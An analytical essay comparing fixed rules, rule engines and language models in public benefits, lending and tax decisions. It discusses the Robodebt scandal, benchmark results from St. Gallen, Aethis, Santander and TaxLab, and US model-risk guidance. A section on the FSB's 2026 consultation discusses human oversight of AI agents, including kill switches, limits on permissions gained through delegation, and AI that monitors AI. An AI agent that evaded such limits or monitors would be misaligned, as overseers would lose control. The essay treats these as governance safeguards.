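In 2021, the Federal Court found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. It also paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million.

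In its 2023 *Report*, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said no change in the law was necessary. From 2017, tribunal members ruled against debts based on averaging, and the department kept using the method without appealing the rulings. The commission heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It found that the scheme cost about A$971 million and saved about A$406 million.

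Robodebt had several of the qualities that defenders of rules value. The formula was repeatable, officials could trace every debt to it, and ministers had approved it. But the fortnightly income test was a defining rule that required actual income, and officials used averaging as a proxy rule to estimate it. The people who adopted averaging had no power to change the test that Parliament had set, so averaging also lacked legitimacy.

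A better model might have estimated Liam's fortnightly earnings more accurately and raised fewer false debts, but it would not have solved the legal problem, because the government would still have been demanding money without evidence that he owed it. The formula's simplicity helped its critics, who could redo the arithmetic by hand. The commission recommended that agencies let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and that people affected have a clear way to seek review.

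### Rules, standards and cheaper judgement

Legal scholars compared fixed rules with case-by-case judgement long before language models could apply rules or judge cases. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard. In *Rules versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) argued that the difference is whether lawmakers work out the content of the law before anyone acts or a court does so afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write and less to apply.

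In simplified form, a rule is cheaper than a standard when *n*(*s* − *r*) > *d*, where *n* is the number of cases, *s* and *r* are the costs of deciding one case under the standard and under the rule, and *d* is the extra cost of writing the rule. If the rule costs an extra $90,000 to write, and a case costs $100 to decide under the standard but $10 under the rule, the rule breaks even after 1,000 cases. If a language model cuts the cost of deciding a case under the standard to $12, the rule breaks even only after 45,000 cases.

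Cheap AI judgement therefore weakens the economic case for a rule, especially for uncommon cases. But Kaplow also counted the costs to people who must predict how the law will treat them. Nora can work out her debt ratio before she applies, whereas she can't work out how a model will later interpret a standard, however little the model costs to run. Kaplow's analysis compares costs, so it leaves open who has the right to decide what the standard means.

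In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted that AI would make both rules and standards obsolete. Lawmakers would state a goal, such as the best balance between road deaths and travel time, and software would turn it into a specific instruction for each situation, which they called a microdirective. A driver might see a limit of 48 miles an hour, calculated for that road, the weather and her driving experience. She would know the limit in advance, as with a rule, and it would suit her circumstances, as with a standard. Niblett is a co-founder of Blue J, which sells AI software for tax law.

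The proposal suits proxy rules such as speed limits, which stand in for danger, because software may estimate the danger better. Someone must still decide how many minutes of travel are worth one death, a value judgement that data can't settle. A benefit entitlement often has no further goal to optimise, or has several conflicting goals that legislators deliberately left unreconciled. A language model that judges an application after it arrives doesn't provide a microdirective, because the applicant gets no instruction in advance.

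### Formulas and experts

Psychologists have better evidence on a related comparison, between formulas and the judgement of clinicians and other experts. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two on predictions such as who would succeed in training or reoffend on parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) examined 136 studies. Formulas did clearly better in 63, experts in 8, and the remaining 65 showed little difference.

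The formulas can be simple. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares ways of predicting faculty members' later ratings of graduate students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with those ratings, where 1 would be perfect. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the quality of the student's college reached 0.48. A formula fitted to imitate the committee reached 0.25, better than the committee, because it applied the committee's priorities the same way every time.

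These studies support using fixed formulas over unaided judgement, but not hand-written rules over AI. A machine-learning score is also a formula, so it belongs with the methods that did better in Meehl's comparison. The studies also don't show that a particular rule works, because the formulas that did better had been tested against outcomes, and a bank's 24-month threshold may never have been. Language models, which the studies were too early to include, are harder to classify because they apply fixed parameters, like a formula, but read a whole file and form an overall judgement, like an expert.

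Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. If a highly accurate formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer learns that he has just broken his leg, the observer should ignore the formula. Such exceptions are rare and obvious, though, and people tend to find exceptions far more often than they occur. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) noted that experts who could override a formula generally did worse than the formula alone. A bank that lets underwriters overrule its score should therefore record each override and check whether it improved the result.

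### Interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the choice between crude rules and opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that a computer can learn a model from data and still produce one that people can read in full. One of her examples predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

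```
if age 18–20 and male:                       predict arrest
else if age 21–23 and 2–3 prior offences:    predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences:          predict arrest
else:                                        predict no arrest
```

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score used in US courts that may draw on more than 130 facts about a defendant. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, 2018) reported a similar result with a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions. The formula was right about 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS.

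Rudin objects to explaining an opaque model afterwards because the explanation comes from a second, simpler model. If the two models agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and a loan applicant can't tell which group she is in. If they always agreed, the lender could discard the opaque model and use the simple one. With limited data, many different models usually fit about equally well, so Rudin also expects that for many problems at least one of them will be readable.

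For proxy rules, this is a serious alternative. A bank could learn a short list of rules from past loans, have its committee approve it, and run it in the existing rule engine. That would keep the trace and the approval while replacing guesses about job tenure with tested conditions. The list would still become outdated, and a readable rule can be unacceptable, as the use of sex in Rudin's example suggests. Her evidence is strongest for data in columns, such as ages and payment histories. It applies much less to contracts, medical notes and other text, where language models are most useful.

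### Rebuilding the process around AI

Some writers think that adding AI to existing rules preserves the wrong process. Volkov (2026) argues in *Banks are adding AI to a model that AI makes obsolete* that banks must rebuild their operating models around AI. In *Banks that fail to rebuild themselves as AI-native risk irrelevancy*, Arora wants core systems rebuilt around AI tools that inform decisions from underwriting to compliance. Arora works for Bloomberg, which sells data and software to financial firms. McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on this kind of change, reports in *Extracting value from AI in banking* that its work with hundreds of companies shows the need for "a fundamental rewiring of how a company operates".

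These commercial interests don't make the argument wrong, and economic history offers some support for it. Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that American factories gained little at first from replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners put a motor on each machine and rearranged the building. Likewise, a bank that uses AI to read payslips in seconds may save little time if the file then waits a week for an underwriter.

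But a bank can redesign a process without giving AI authority over its outcomes. Michael Hammer (1990), a consultant, described such a redesign in *Reengineering Work*. Clerks at Ford had been matching 14 items across orders, delivery records and invoices before paying suppliers. Ford abolished the invoice and had a computer match three items when the goods arrived, which let it cut its accounts payable staff by 75%. The new process relied more on fixed rules than the old one.

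In *Bankers are asking the wrong questions about artificial intelligence*, Singh (2026) more cautiously argues that AI is only as good as the systems it helps automate. The case for rebuilding is therefore strongest where the old steps exist only because clerks or older software needed them. But a bank that saves time by removing a step that checks a legal entitlement may repeat Robodebt's mistake.

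### Where should people be accountable?

If rules or models make most decisions, people can either review individual outputs or take responsibility for the rules that produce them. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, raised this issue in a June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. One of its 12 practices covers human oversight, which can range from approving every decision to setting limits on an AI agent, keeping a switch to stop it, or letting customers appeal. For oversight to be effective, the people in charge need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The FSB advises firms to investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged.

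Reviewing every step becomes impractical as agents multiply. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the Board accepts this in its consultation report, noting that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them. Suppose a bank's agents handle 1,000 tasks a day with 200 steps each. At ten seconds a step, checking them all would take about 556 hours a day, the full working day of some 70 people. If the same bank adopted 30 new rules a month and spent two hours reviewing each, that would take only 60 hours a month.

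More than 120 organisations and individuals responded, according to the FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026). GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* makes the clearest case for holding people accountable for designing rules, overseeing how they are turned into code and handling the cases they refer, as well as reviewing outputs in real time. Under its design, a model could propose a payment, but a separate layer of approved policies and verified facts would have to authorise it, leaving a record that an outsider could replay. Malka Sprung, who wrote the paper attached to the response, founded GOLDAi and has applied for a patent on parts of this design. She reports that a prototype meets its requirements but does not compare it with other approaches.

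Both GOLDAi and The Asian Banker cite a bank in the consultation report where an agent proposes fraud-detection rules and staff approve each one before it takes effect. The agent helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and fraud losses in the first half of the 2026 financial year were more than 20% lower than a year earlier. The bank may have made other changes too, so the agent's share of the improvement is unclear. Still, the case shows that a large bank can have people approve rules, rather than payments, without an obvious loss of performance.

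People designed the Robodebt rule and lawyers reviewed it, but officials went ahead despite their advice. Staff who checked each debt against payslips might have caught the errors that the rule's designers ignored. A bank that stops reviewing every output should therefore still check a random sample against original evidence, and give someone the power to suspend a rule when appeals against it keep succeeding.

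Other respondents proposed ways to decide which actions need a person. Ramasamy S suggested limiting what each agent may do and applying the same limits to any agents it creates, so that it can't gain permissions by delegating. Devin wanted firms to have evidence that relying on AI was justified at the moment of decision, without reviewing every output by hand. MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation* warned of correlated control failure, in which the checks at many institutions fail together. This is a particular risk if the AI that monitors other AI comes from the same few suppliers.

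The FSB's final report, published on 15 October 2026, added material on AI agents and documentation. Its 12 practices remain voluntary, according to DIGIT. They call for human oversight in proportion to an application's risk, complexity and autonomy. None specifically requires the separate authorisation step that GOLDAi proposed, so each institution can still choose whether its people approve the rules, the outputs or both.

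## Can language models apply written rules as reliably as a rule engine?

On short, clear sets of rules, the best language models now make very few mistakes. Rule engines are still more reliable when a case involves a long series of rules, when the answer must be a complete list, or when an organisation needs results to stay the same from month to month. The size of that advantage is uncertain because several of the teams that measured it also build rule engines. In addition, most of the tests used rules to produce the correct answers, so an engine holding those rules would almost certainly match them.

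### Long interviews and complete lists

Handschuh and colleagues measured the effect of interview length using invented intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions. In one design, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) applied all the rules itself during the conversation. In the hybrid design, rules determined each question and the decision, while the model phrased the questions and judged whether each reply answered the question asked. The team set the designs and success criteria before the runs.

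| Questions in the interview | Correct decisions, model alone | Correct decisions, hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 48 | 58 or more of 60 | All |
| 64 | 39 of 60 | All |
| 96 | 31 of 60 | All |

The hybrid made the correct decision in all 770 of its runs. The model alone made 50 errors at the two longest lengths, and the team classed 45 of them as unsafe.

The model's error rate per question seems to have risen somewhere between interviews of 48 and 64 questions, because the extra chances for error in longer interviews don't fully explain the fall. If the chance of error at each question were fixed, and one error made the decision wrong, a rate of about 0.7% per question would produce both the 39 and the 31. But that rate would also have produced about 17 wrong decisions in the 60 interviews at 48 questions, where the model got at most two wrong.

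Reasoning made a large difference. With it switched off, the same model decided 10 of 30 conversations correctly on its own and all 30 in the hybrid. The team also tested six models that an organisation can run on its own computers, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). None met the team's standard on its own, but one with 9 billion parameters was good enough for single decisions in the hybrid. That result matters to a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside supplier.

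Even a model that handled individual cases well had difficulty producing complete lists. The test covered a portfolio of 100 agreements containing 376 documents. At a low reasoning setting, the model alone correctly answered questions about single decisions and four-step chains of reasoning, but it got none of the six questions that required an exact list right. When the model extracted the facts and the lists were then compiled by applying rules to them, all ten answers were correct. A bank would face the same problem if it asked a model which of its existing loans exceed a new debt ceiling.

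In a test of telephone triage with 14 simulated callers, a language model alone initially did better than a hybrid of model and rules, getting 274 of 280 runs right against the hybrid's 243. The hybrid's errors all had one cause, which the team corrected in the component that judged callers' replies. The hybrid then got 278 of 280 right, and 199 of 200 with new callers, about level with the model alone. The rules couldn't prevent errors caused by misjudged replies, but the recorded verdicts made the fault easy to find.

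Most of these tests used invented protocols and one family of models, and the team tested its own engine. The threshold of about 64 questions could be quite different for another model or for real applicants, who give less tidy answers.

### Where a model alone is enough

Handschuh and colleagues list four situations in which the model alone did as well as the hybrid or better. One is when the set of rules is small. They found no measurable loss of accuracy with up to 48 questions, so Nora's bank, which has six rules, couldn't justify an engine on accuracy alone.

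Another case is a clean file handled by a strong model. In a review of five tidy documents, the model alone was right in all 12 runs. It took a third as long as the hybrid and cost 0.28 cents per case, compared with 0.72 cents for the hybrid. The difference comes to $440 over 100,000 cases, which is trivial compared with the cost of one bad loan.

The third situation is a choice based on cost. The model processes a long prompt full of rules again at every turn, but suppliers discount text they have already processed. With that discount, the two designs cost about the same at 64 and 96 questions. For the portfolio of agreements, extracting the facts cost 43.6 cents once, while using the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question. If applying the rules then costs almost nothing, the extraction pays for itself after about 37 questions.

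The last is a small model that fails a strict quotation check. An open model with 8 billion parameters extracted 60% of values correctly on its own but only 45% in the hybrid. A bank that adds a check like this should count the correct answers the check rejects as well as the wrong ones.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Even a single rule can be difficult if its exceptions have exceptions. Simpson and colleagues tested their company Aethis's engine on this problem with an invented law on spacecraft crews. Applicants need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence, unless they are 60 or older. That exemption doesn't apply to orbital missions. Separately, anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt, regardless of age or mission. The whole chain reduces to three routes, any of which is enough:

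```
flight_ready = (hours >= 500 and has_licence)
            or (age >= 60 and not orbital)
            or (hours >= 1000)
```

| Applicant | Hours and licence | Age exemption | 1,000-hour exemption | Flight-ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | No, lacks a licence | No, under 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Aged 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital mission | Yes | No, mission is orbital | No, one hour short | Yes |
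| Aged 60, 999 hours, no licence, orbital mission | No, lacks a licence | No, mission is orbital | No, one hour short | No |

The first two applicants come from the Aethis tests, and the third is added for contrast. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected the first two on all three attempts. The second applicant qualifies by the ordinary route, so the two exemptions they narrowly miss are irrelevant. GPT-5.4 answered both cases correctly every time.

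The full benchmark has 225 scenarios and covers eight models, though not every model was tested on every scenario. Each model received the text of the rules, the applicant's facts as labelled values and a general instruction to assess eligibility. Each model answered three times per scenario, and the majority answer counted. On 56 scenarios about the UK's citizenship knowledge test, every model tested answered all of them correctly. On 43 scenarios about the UK's English-language requirement, the three strongest models answered all of them correctly, while GPT-5-nano, a small model, answered 21 correctly.

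The models made more errors on the deeper chains. On 68 spacecraft scenarios, GPT-5.4 got all 68 right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 62 and Opus 4.6 got 61. On 58 construction insurance scenarios, GPT-5.4 got 56 right. The rule engine matched the expected answer in all 225 scenarios, but the expected answers came from its own rules.

Aethis took the seven spacecraft cases that Opus 4.6 got wrong and ran each one ten more times. All 70 answers were wrong, so a majority vote would not have corrected any of the seven errors. A prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals, lowering the score from 61 to 44. Simpson and colleagues tried only one such prompt systematically, so a better one may exist.

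These failure rates are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary cases. Aethis wrote some of the spacecraft scenarios after seeing where models failed. An immigration solicitor wrote the citizenship scenarios, but the lead author, who isn't a lawyer, wrote the insurance ones, and no insurance specialist checked them.

Aethis proposes that language models draft the rules but not apply them, similar to the drafting arrangement in the St. Gallen catalogue. The model cites the clause behind each rule, and specialists supply the test cases. A solver, a program that evaluates logical and arithmetic conditions exactly, then applies the approved rules to each applicant in under a millisecond. By comparison, a GPT-5.4 answer took two to five seconds and cost about two cents.

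The solver applies the rules exactly as written, including any misreading of the law that the test cases missed. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge this and say their design moves uncertainty to a stage where people can inspect it.

### The same name, different answers

In April 2026, Aethis repeated its tests with the same prompts, test program and model names. Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right, up from 61, and Sonnet 4.6 got 60, down from 62. GPT-5.4 got every construction scenario right, including 16 new ones. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced a new version of these models.

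Random variation could explain the smaller changes, but probably not the rise for Opus 4.6, which had repeatedly failed the same seven scenarios in March. The most likely explanation is a change by the supplier. Most of the changes were improvements, but even an improvement alters a bank's decisions without the bank's approval.

A bank can ask its supplier for a fixed version of the model, but can use it only while the supplier keeps it running. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.3 between the two rounds of testing, so Aethis couldn't repeat its tests of that model. The bank can also rerun a set of old cases every week and look for changed answers. If an update alters one answer in 100, a random set of 300 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one altered answer (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

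Testers' mistakes can look like changes in a model. An early version of the Aethis paper gave GPT-5.3 a score of 27% on 11 difficult scenarios, but the test program had cut off some of its replies, and the corrected score was 64%. The team also withdrew a claim that GPT-5.4 did worse with its reasoning set to low, after the model got all 11 answers right in a repeat test at that setting.

Aethis wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios because the strongest models had caught up with the engine on the original ones. The engine and GPT-5.4 with low reasoning both got all 20 right. At its default setting, which uses no extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 19. Sonnet 4.6 also got 19, and the newer Opus 4.7 got 18. A bank therefore has to approve a model's settings along with its version.

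A rule engine is not subject to silent updates, but its mistakes also persist. If it wrongly rejects 59-year-old veterans, it will keep doing so until someone notices.

### A policy in the prompt against hard gates

Putting a bank's policy in a prompt is quicker than coding it. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026) tested whether a prompt is enough. They work in the AI lab of the Spanish banking group Santander. Their invented cases, such as credit applications and sanctions checks, each had a risk score, an amount, a measure of how complete the file was and up to five warning flags. The model had to approve, approve conditionally, escalate, defer or decline each case, and give its reasons.

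One system had only the written policy. The other added hard gates, such as rules to decline any case with both a risk score above 0.9 and a sanctions flag, or to defer any file less than 15% complete. It also had three other controls, including a check that rejected very short or repetitive reasons. The researchers ran both systems on 300 cases in each of four conditions. In the ordinary condition, the gates settled about a third of the cases.

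The main measure of accuracy was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the correct answers and about 0 for guessing. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is:

```
MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN)
      / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))
```

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong "yes" and "no" answers. Suppose 10 of 100 payments are fraudulent. A program that never flags anything is 90% accurate, but its coefficient is conventionally 0 because it doesn't distinguish fraudulent payments from good ones. A program that catches 8 frauds and wrongly flags 8 good payments is also 90% accurate, but its coefficient is 0.58. The Santander study used a version of the coefficient for five possible decisions, which was 0.43 with the written policy alone and 0.88 with the added controls.

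The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the researchers generated the correct answers with a formula that applied thresholds to risk, flags and completeness. The gates test the same facts, so they were likely to agree with the formula.

The study also examined deferrals, which are useful only if they identify what is missing for a reviewer. A computer scored each one against a checklist of features, such as naming a warning flag or explaining why the gap prevents a decision. Deferrals that scored below 0.3 for either detail or explanation counted as empty. An example was that the case "requires further review due to the complexity of the situation". With the policy alone, 27% of deferrals were empty, compared with 7% with the added controls.

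The gates took clear cases away from the model but did not improve its explanations of the rest. When a gate defers a case, it fills in a template with the exact figures and threshold, and the researchers automatically gave every such deferral full marks. About 41% of the deferrals that the model itself wrote in the gated system were still empty. The overall figure was only 7%, so templates must have supplied roughly four in five deferrals. The check on the model's reasons measured length and variety of words, which a vague paragraph can satisfy.

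Even the fall from 27% to 7% could be chance (adjusted p = 0.16, above the usual limit of 0.05), because the model deferred few cases when it had only the policy. The difference was clearer when the researchers removed information from the files. Only 9% of the gated system's deferrals were then empty, but its accuracy coefficient fell to 0.29. The researchers conclude that good explanations and correct decisions need separate tests. But they set the correct answers before removing the information, so a system could be marked wrong for sensibly deferring an incomplete file.

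The gated system was also more consistent when the researchers reversed the order of the facts and softened the language about risk without changing the numbers. The policy-only system changed its decision in 33% of cases and the gated system in 26%. The gated system's rate was still high because the model, rather than the gates, decided most of its cases.

The study used only Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. Newer models would probably follow a short written policy much better, given the results from St. Gallen and Aethis. The experiment therefore shows the risk of relying on a weak model, but not how much gates would help a strong one.

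### Tax returns

Tax is a demanding test because the rules depend heavily on each other and one wrong line can make a return wrong. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a 2026 benchmark from Columbia University, contains 55 invented US federal returns for the 2025 tax year. An AI agent gets official guidance, an empty workbook and some of the taxpayer's facts. It has to notice what is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the question asked. The time limit is 30 minutes.

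In 64.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, got every field right that an accountant had marked as important. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final result most often, in 81.8% of cases, and got 91.9% of the important fields right. A tax return can therefore show the right refund or bill and still contain a mistake, which could matter if the tax authority later questions it.

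The stronger models' mistakes clustered in a few areas. Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average. That deduction covers only costs above 7.5% of a measure of income, so a taxpayer with $60,000 of income and $7,000 of costs can deduct $2,500. An earlier error in the income or the costs also makes the deduction wrong. A tax software maker could use an agent to gather the facts and a rule engine to calculate the deduction.

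*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, tests only the calculation. It supplies four models with all the information needed for 51 fairly simple tax returns. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32.35% of the returns completely right, or 51.96% when each line could be off by up to $5.

Many of these small errors came from calculating tax with the rates instead of using the printed table, which the official instructions require for incomes under $100,000. The researchers give the example of a head of household with $26,000 of taxable income. Claude Opus 4 applied 10% to the first $16,550 and 12% to the other $9,450, for a total of $2,789. The table gives $2,792 for any income from $26,000 up to $26,050. The model's method was sensible and its arithmetic was correct, but its answer was wrong because the table determines the tax owed.

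The two tests differ, so the rise from 32% to 64% doesn't measure progress. TaxLab's agents had tools and guidance but had to find missing facts, while the 2025 models had all the facts but no tools. Official guidance raised GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect TaxLab returns by 7.3 percentage points.

### Where the correct answers came from

A rule engine that uses the same rules as the answer key scores 100% even if those rules misstate the law. DAPLab produced its correct tax returns by running 3,142 coded tax rules. Bock and colleagues, who work for the tax software company Column Tax, checked their correct returns with the company's tax engine and set the engine's score at 100%. The correct Santander answers came from a scoring formula, and the correct Aethis answers came from the rules its engine runs.

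Suppose a programmer codes the spacecraft exemption as "over 60" instead of "60 or older", and the same code produces the answer key. The engine wrongly refuses an applicant who is exactly 60, but this is marked correct because it matches the key. A language model that applies the law correctly approves the applicant and is marked wrong.

The St. Gallen catalogue lists this circular evaluation as a faulty design. It recommends fixing the cases, answers and criteria before the first model runs, and deriving the answers from rules or from faults that the testers have planted. This stops developers from adjusting the test to suit their results. But answers derived from rules can't be used to check whether those rules are right, so someone has to work out the answers from the original law without seeing the code.

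The flaw affects the engine's score more than the model's. If the answer key is right, the decisions marked as model errors really are wrong. An accountant reviewed every TaxLab rule and return, which makes its key more trustworthy. DAPLab's comparison didn't include a rule engine. The hybrid's 770 correct decisions at St. Gallen weren't guaranteed either, because it relied on a model to judge each reply.

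A fairer comparison needs answers from an outside source. Simpson and colleagues used nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal questions written by other researchers. For each task, they built a set of rules from the published description. Sonnet 4.6 then extracted the facts of each case, and the rule engine applied the rules. They compared the results on 949 cases with those of three models answering alone.

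| System | All nine tasks, 949 cases | Six randomly chosen tasks, 850 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with the engine | 900 (94.8%) | 804 (94.6%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 871 (91.8%) | 796 (93.6%) |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 879 (92.6%) | 791 (93.1%) |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 595 (62.7%) | 506 (59.5%) |

GPT-5.4's low score is mostly due to the prompt. When the prompt included the benchmark's standard worked examples, the model answered "yes" to almost everything on some tasks. On one of these tasks, removing the examples raised its score from 54% to 93%, still below the engine's 97%.

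Over all nine tasks, the engine's lead over the two Claude models is statistically significant. But Aethis picked three of the tasks because they combine several conditions, which suits an engine, and it had refined its guidance for those three using cases that later counted in the results. On the six tasks drawn at random, the engine leads Sonnet 4.6 by about one percentage point and Opus 4.7 by about one and a half, and neither difference is statistically significant.

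The engine's advantage was greatest where several conditions had to hold at once. One of the three chosen tasks asks whether evidence is hearsay, which depends on whether someone made a statement, whether they made it outside court and whether a party is using the statement to prove that what it asserts is true. The engine got 45 of 47 cases right, against 35 for Sonnet 4.6 alone and 39 for Opus 4.7. Most of the random tasks ask for a single judgement, such as whether a clause limits damages, so the engine has little to combine and the result depends on how the model reads the text.

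The engine made 49 errors, despite perfect scores elsewhere. Because the solver applies rules exactly, these errors must come from the extracted facts, the way Aethis wrote the rules, or mistakes in LegalBench's own answers. An organisation choosing between an engine and a model should therefore compare complete systems, including the work of turning law into code.

In five trials by a team in St. Gallen, a model turned one sentence of policy into a rule that passed six hidden test cases, three times at the first attempt and twice after one correction. In a larger set of 36 drafts, error messages that explained the fix raised the number of faulty drafts repaired within two attempts from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15. Models were less good at reviewing finished rules. The team took a set of 64 rules and added one that could never apply. Model reviewers found it in only two or three of ten attempts,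 while an ordinary checking program found it every time. Neither kind of review shows that a rule matches the law, and the drafting trials covered only single sentences, whereas TaxLab uses 3,142 rules.

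## Does the law treat rules and AI models differently?

Some laws treat them differently. US guidance on bank models and the EU's AI Act both depend on the technique a system uses, so a lender can have different duties for two systems that reach the same decision about Nora's loan. Data protection law in the EU and the UK depends on how a decision affects a person and whether a human took a real part in it, so it applies to a table of six rules as much as to a language model.

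### US guidance on bank models

Banks test, document and monitor the quantitative models they rely on, a practice called model risk management. US regulators set out their expectations for it in 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates.

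A machine-learning model that produces a score like Nora's 585 fits that definition. The agencies expect a bank to validate such a model, normally before first use, then compare its output with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. Experts with enough independence and standing to force changes should challenge the model. The effort should grow with the model's importance to the business.

The agencies leave out simple arithmetic, such as Nora's debt ratio, and deterministic rule-based processes with no such theory behind them, such as her bank's loan cap. In a footnote, they also leave out generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a further reason in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026): supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond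 its original purpose, and new technologies may need a different approach.

The new definition is narrower in other ways too. The old one also covered methods based on "mathematical" theories and did not require complexity, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The agencies now expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, whereas the previous threshold was $1 billion.

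### When is a rule a model?

Suppose a credit committee sets the job-tenure requirement at 12 months because that seems prudent. At another bank, analysts study 40,000 past loans, find that defaults fall sharply after nine months in a job, and set the requirement there. Both banks' engines run a single comparison:

```
committee's rule:   if months_in_job < 12: refer
analysts' rule:     if months_in_job < 9:  refer
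```

The agencies exclude rule-based processes "where there are no statistical, economic, or financial theories underpinning their design or use". This exclusion covers the committee's rule but arguably not the analysts' rule, because statistics determined the latter's design, even though the engine performs no statistical calculations when it runs.

A rule that loses the exclusion isn't automatically a model. It must also be a complex method that produces a quantitative estimate, and a single threshold that returns "refer" is not complex and doesn't produce an estimate. A set of 200 tuned thresholds that add up to a risk rating would be much closer to meeting that definition. The exclusion's wording is also ambiguous, because the condition about theories could apply to both rule-based processes and software or only to software. Orrick's list of exclusions follows the second reading, which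 would exempt every deterministic rule. A bank that relied on that reading could treat a heavily tuned system as exempt, so it is safer to record where each threshold came from.

This boundary partly matches the one between defining and proxy rules. A loan cap set by policy needs no statistical validation because it doesn't estimate anything. But a proxy rule based on a guess is also exempt, while one tested against outcomes may not be, so the bank with better evidence has more reason to expect questions about its method.

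### What the exclusions encourage

A bank that wants to avoid model validation could replace its score with hand-written rules, which may predict defaults less well. It could also use a language model instead, which would take the decision outside SR 26-2 but make it harder to reproduce and explain.

A system that combines techniques is only partly exempt. If a language model reads Nora's payslips and supplies her income to a scoring model, the guidance still covers the scoring model. The agencies treat input quality as part of a model's risk, so anyone validating the score would have to ask how often the language model misreads payslips.

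These incentives are weaker than they appear because SR 26-2 isn't enforceable. The agencies state that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practices, and they expect banks to apply their general risk controls to tools outside the guidance. The footnote would not protect a bank whose language model approves thousands of bad loans. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that the agencies left generative AI out because no fixed framework could keep up with it, and that banks still have to govern it.

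Unenforceable guidance can also change behaviour. According to Orrick, SR 11-7 led banks to spend heavily on regular validation, documentation and separate review teams. Examiners applied it more prescriptively than the agencies had intended, especially at small banks. A bank now has less reason to do that work for its scores, and it has no equivalent list of tasks for its language models.

The April changes also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used in money-laundering compliance, without a replacement.

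### Guidance on generative AI since April

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, said the agencies would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The agencies do not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

In June, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that regulators were raising AI in routine bank examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state banking agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources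 Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

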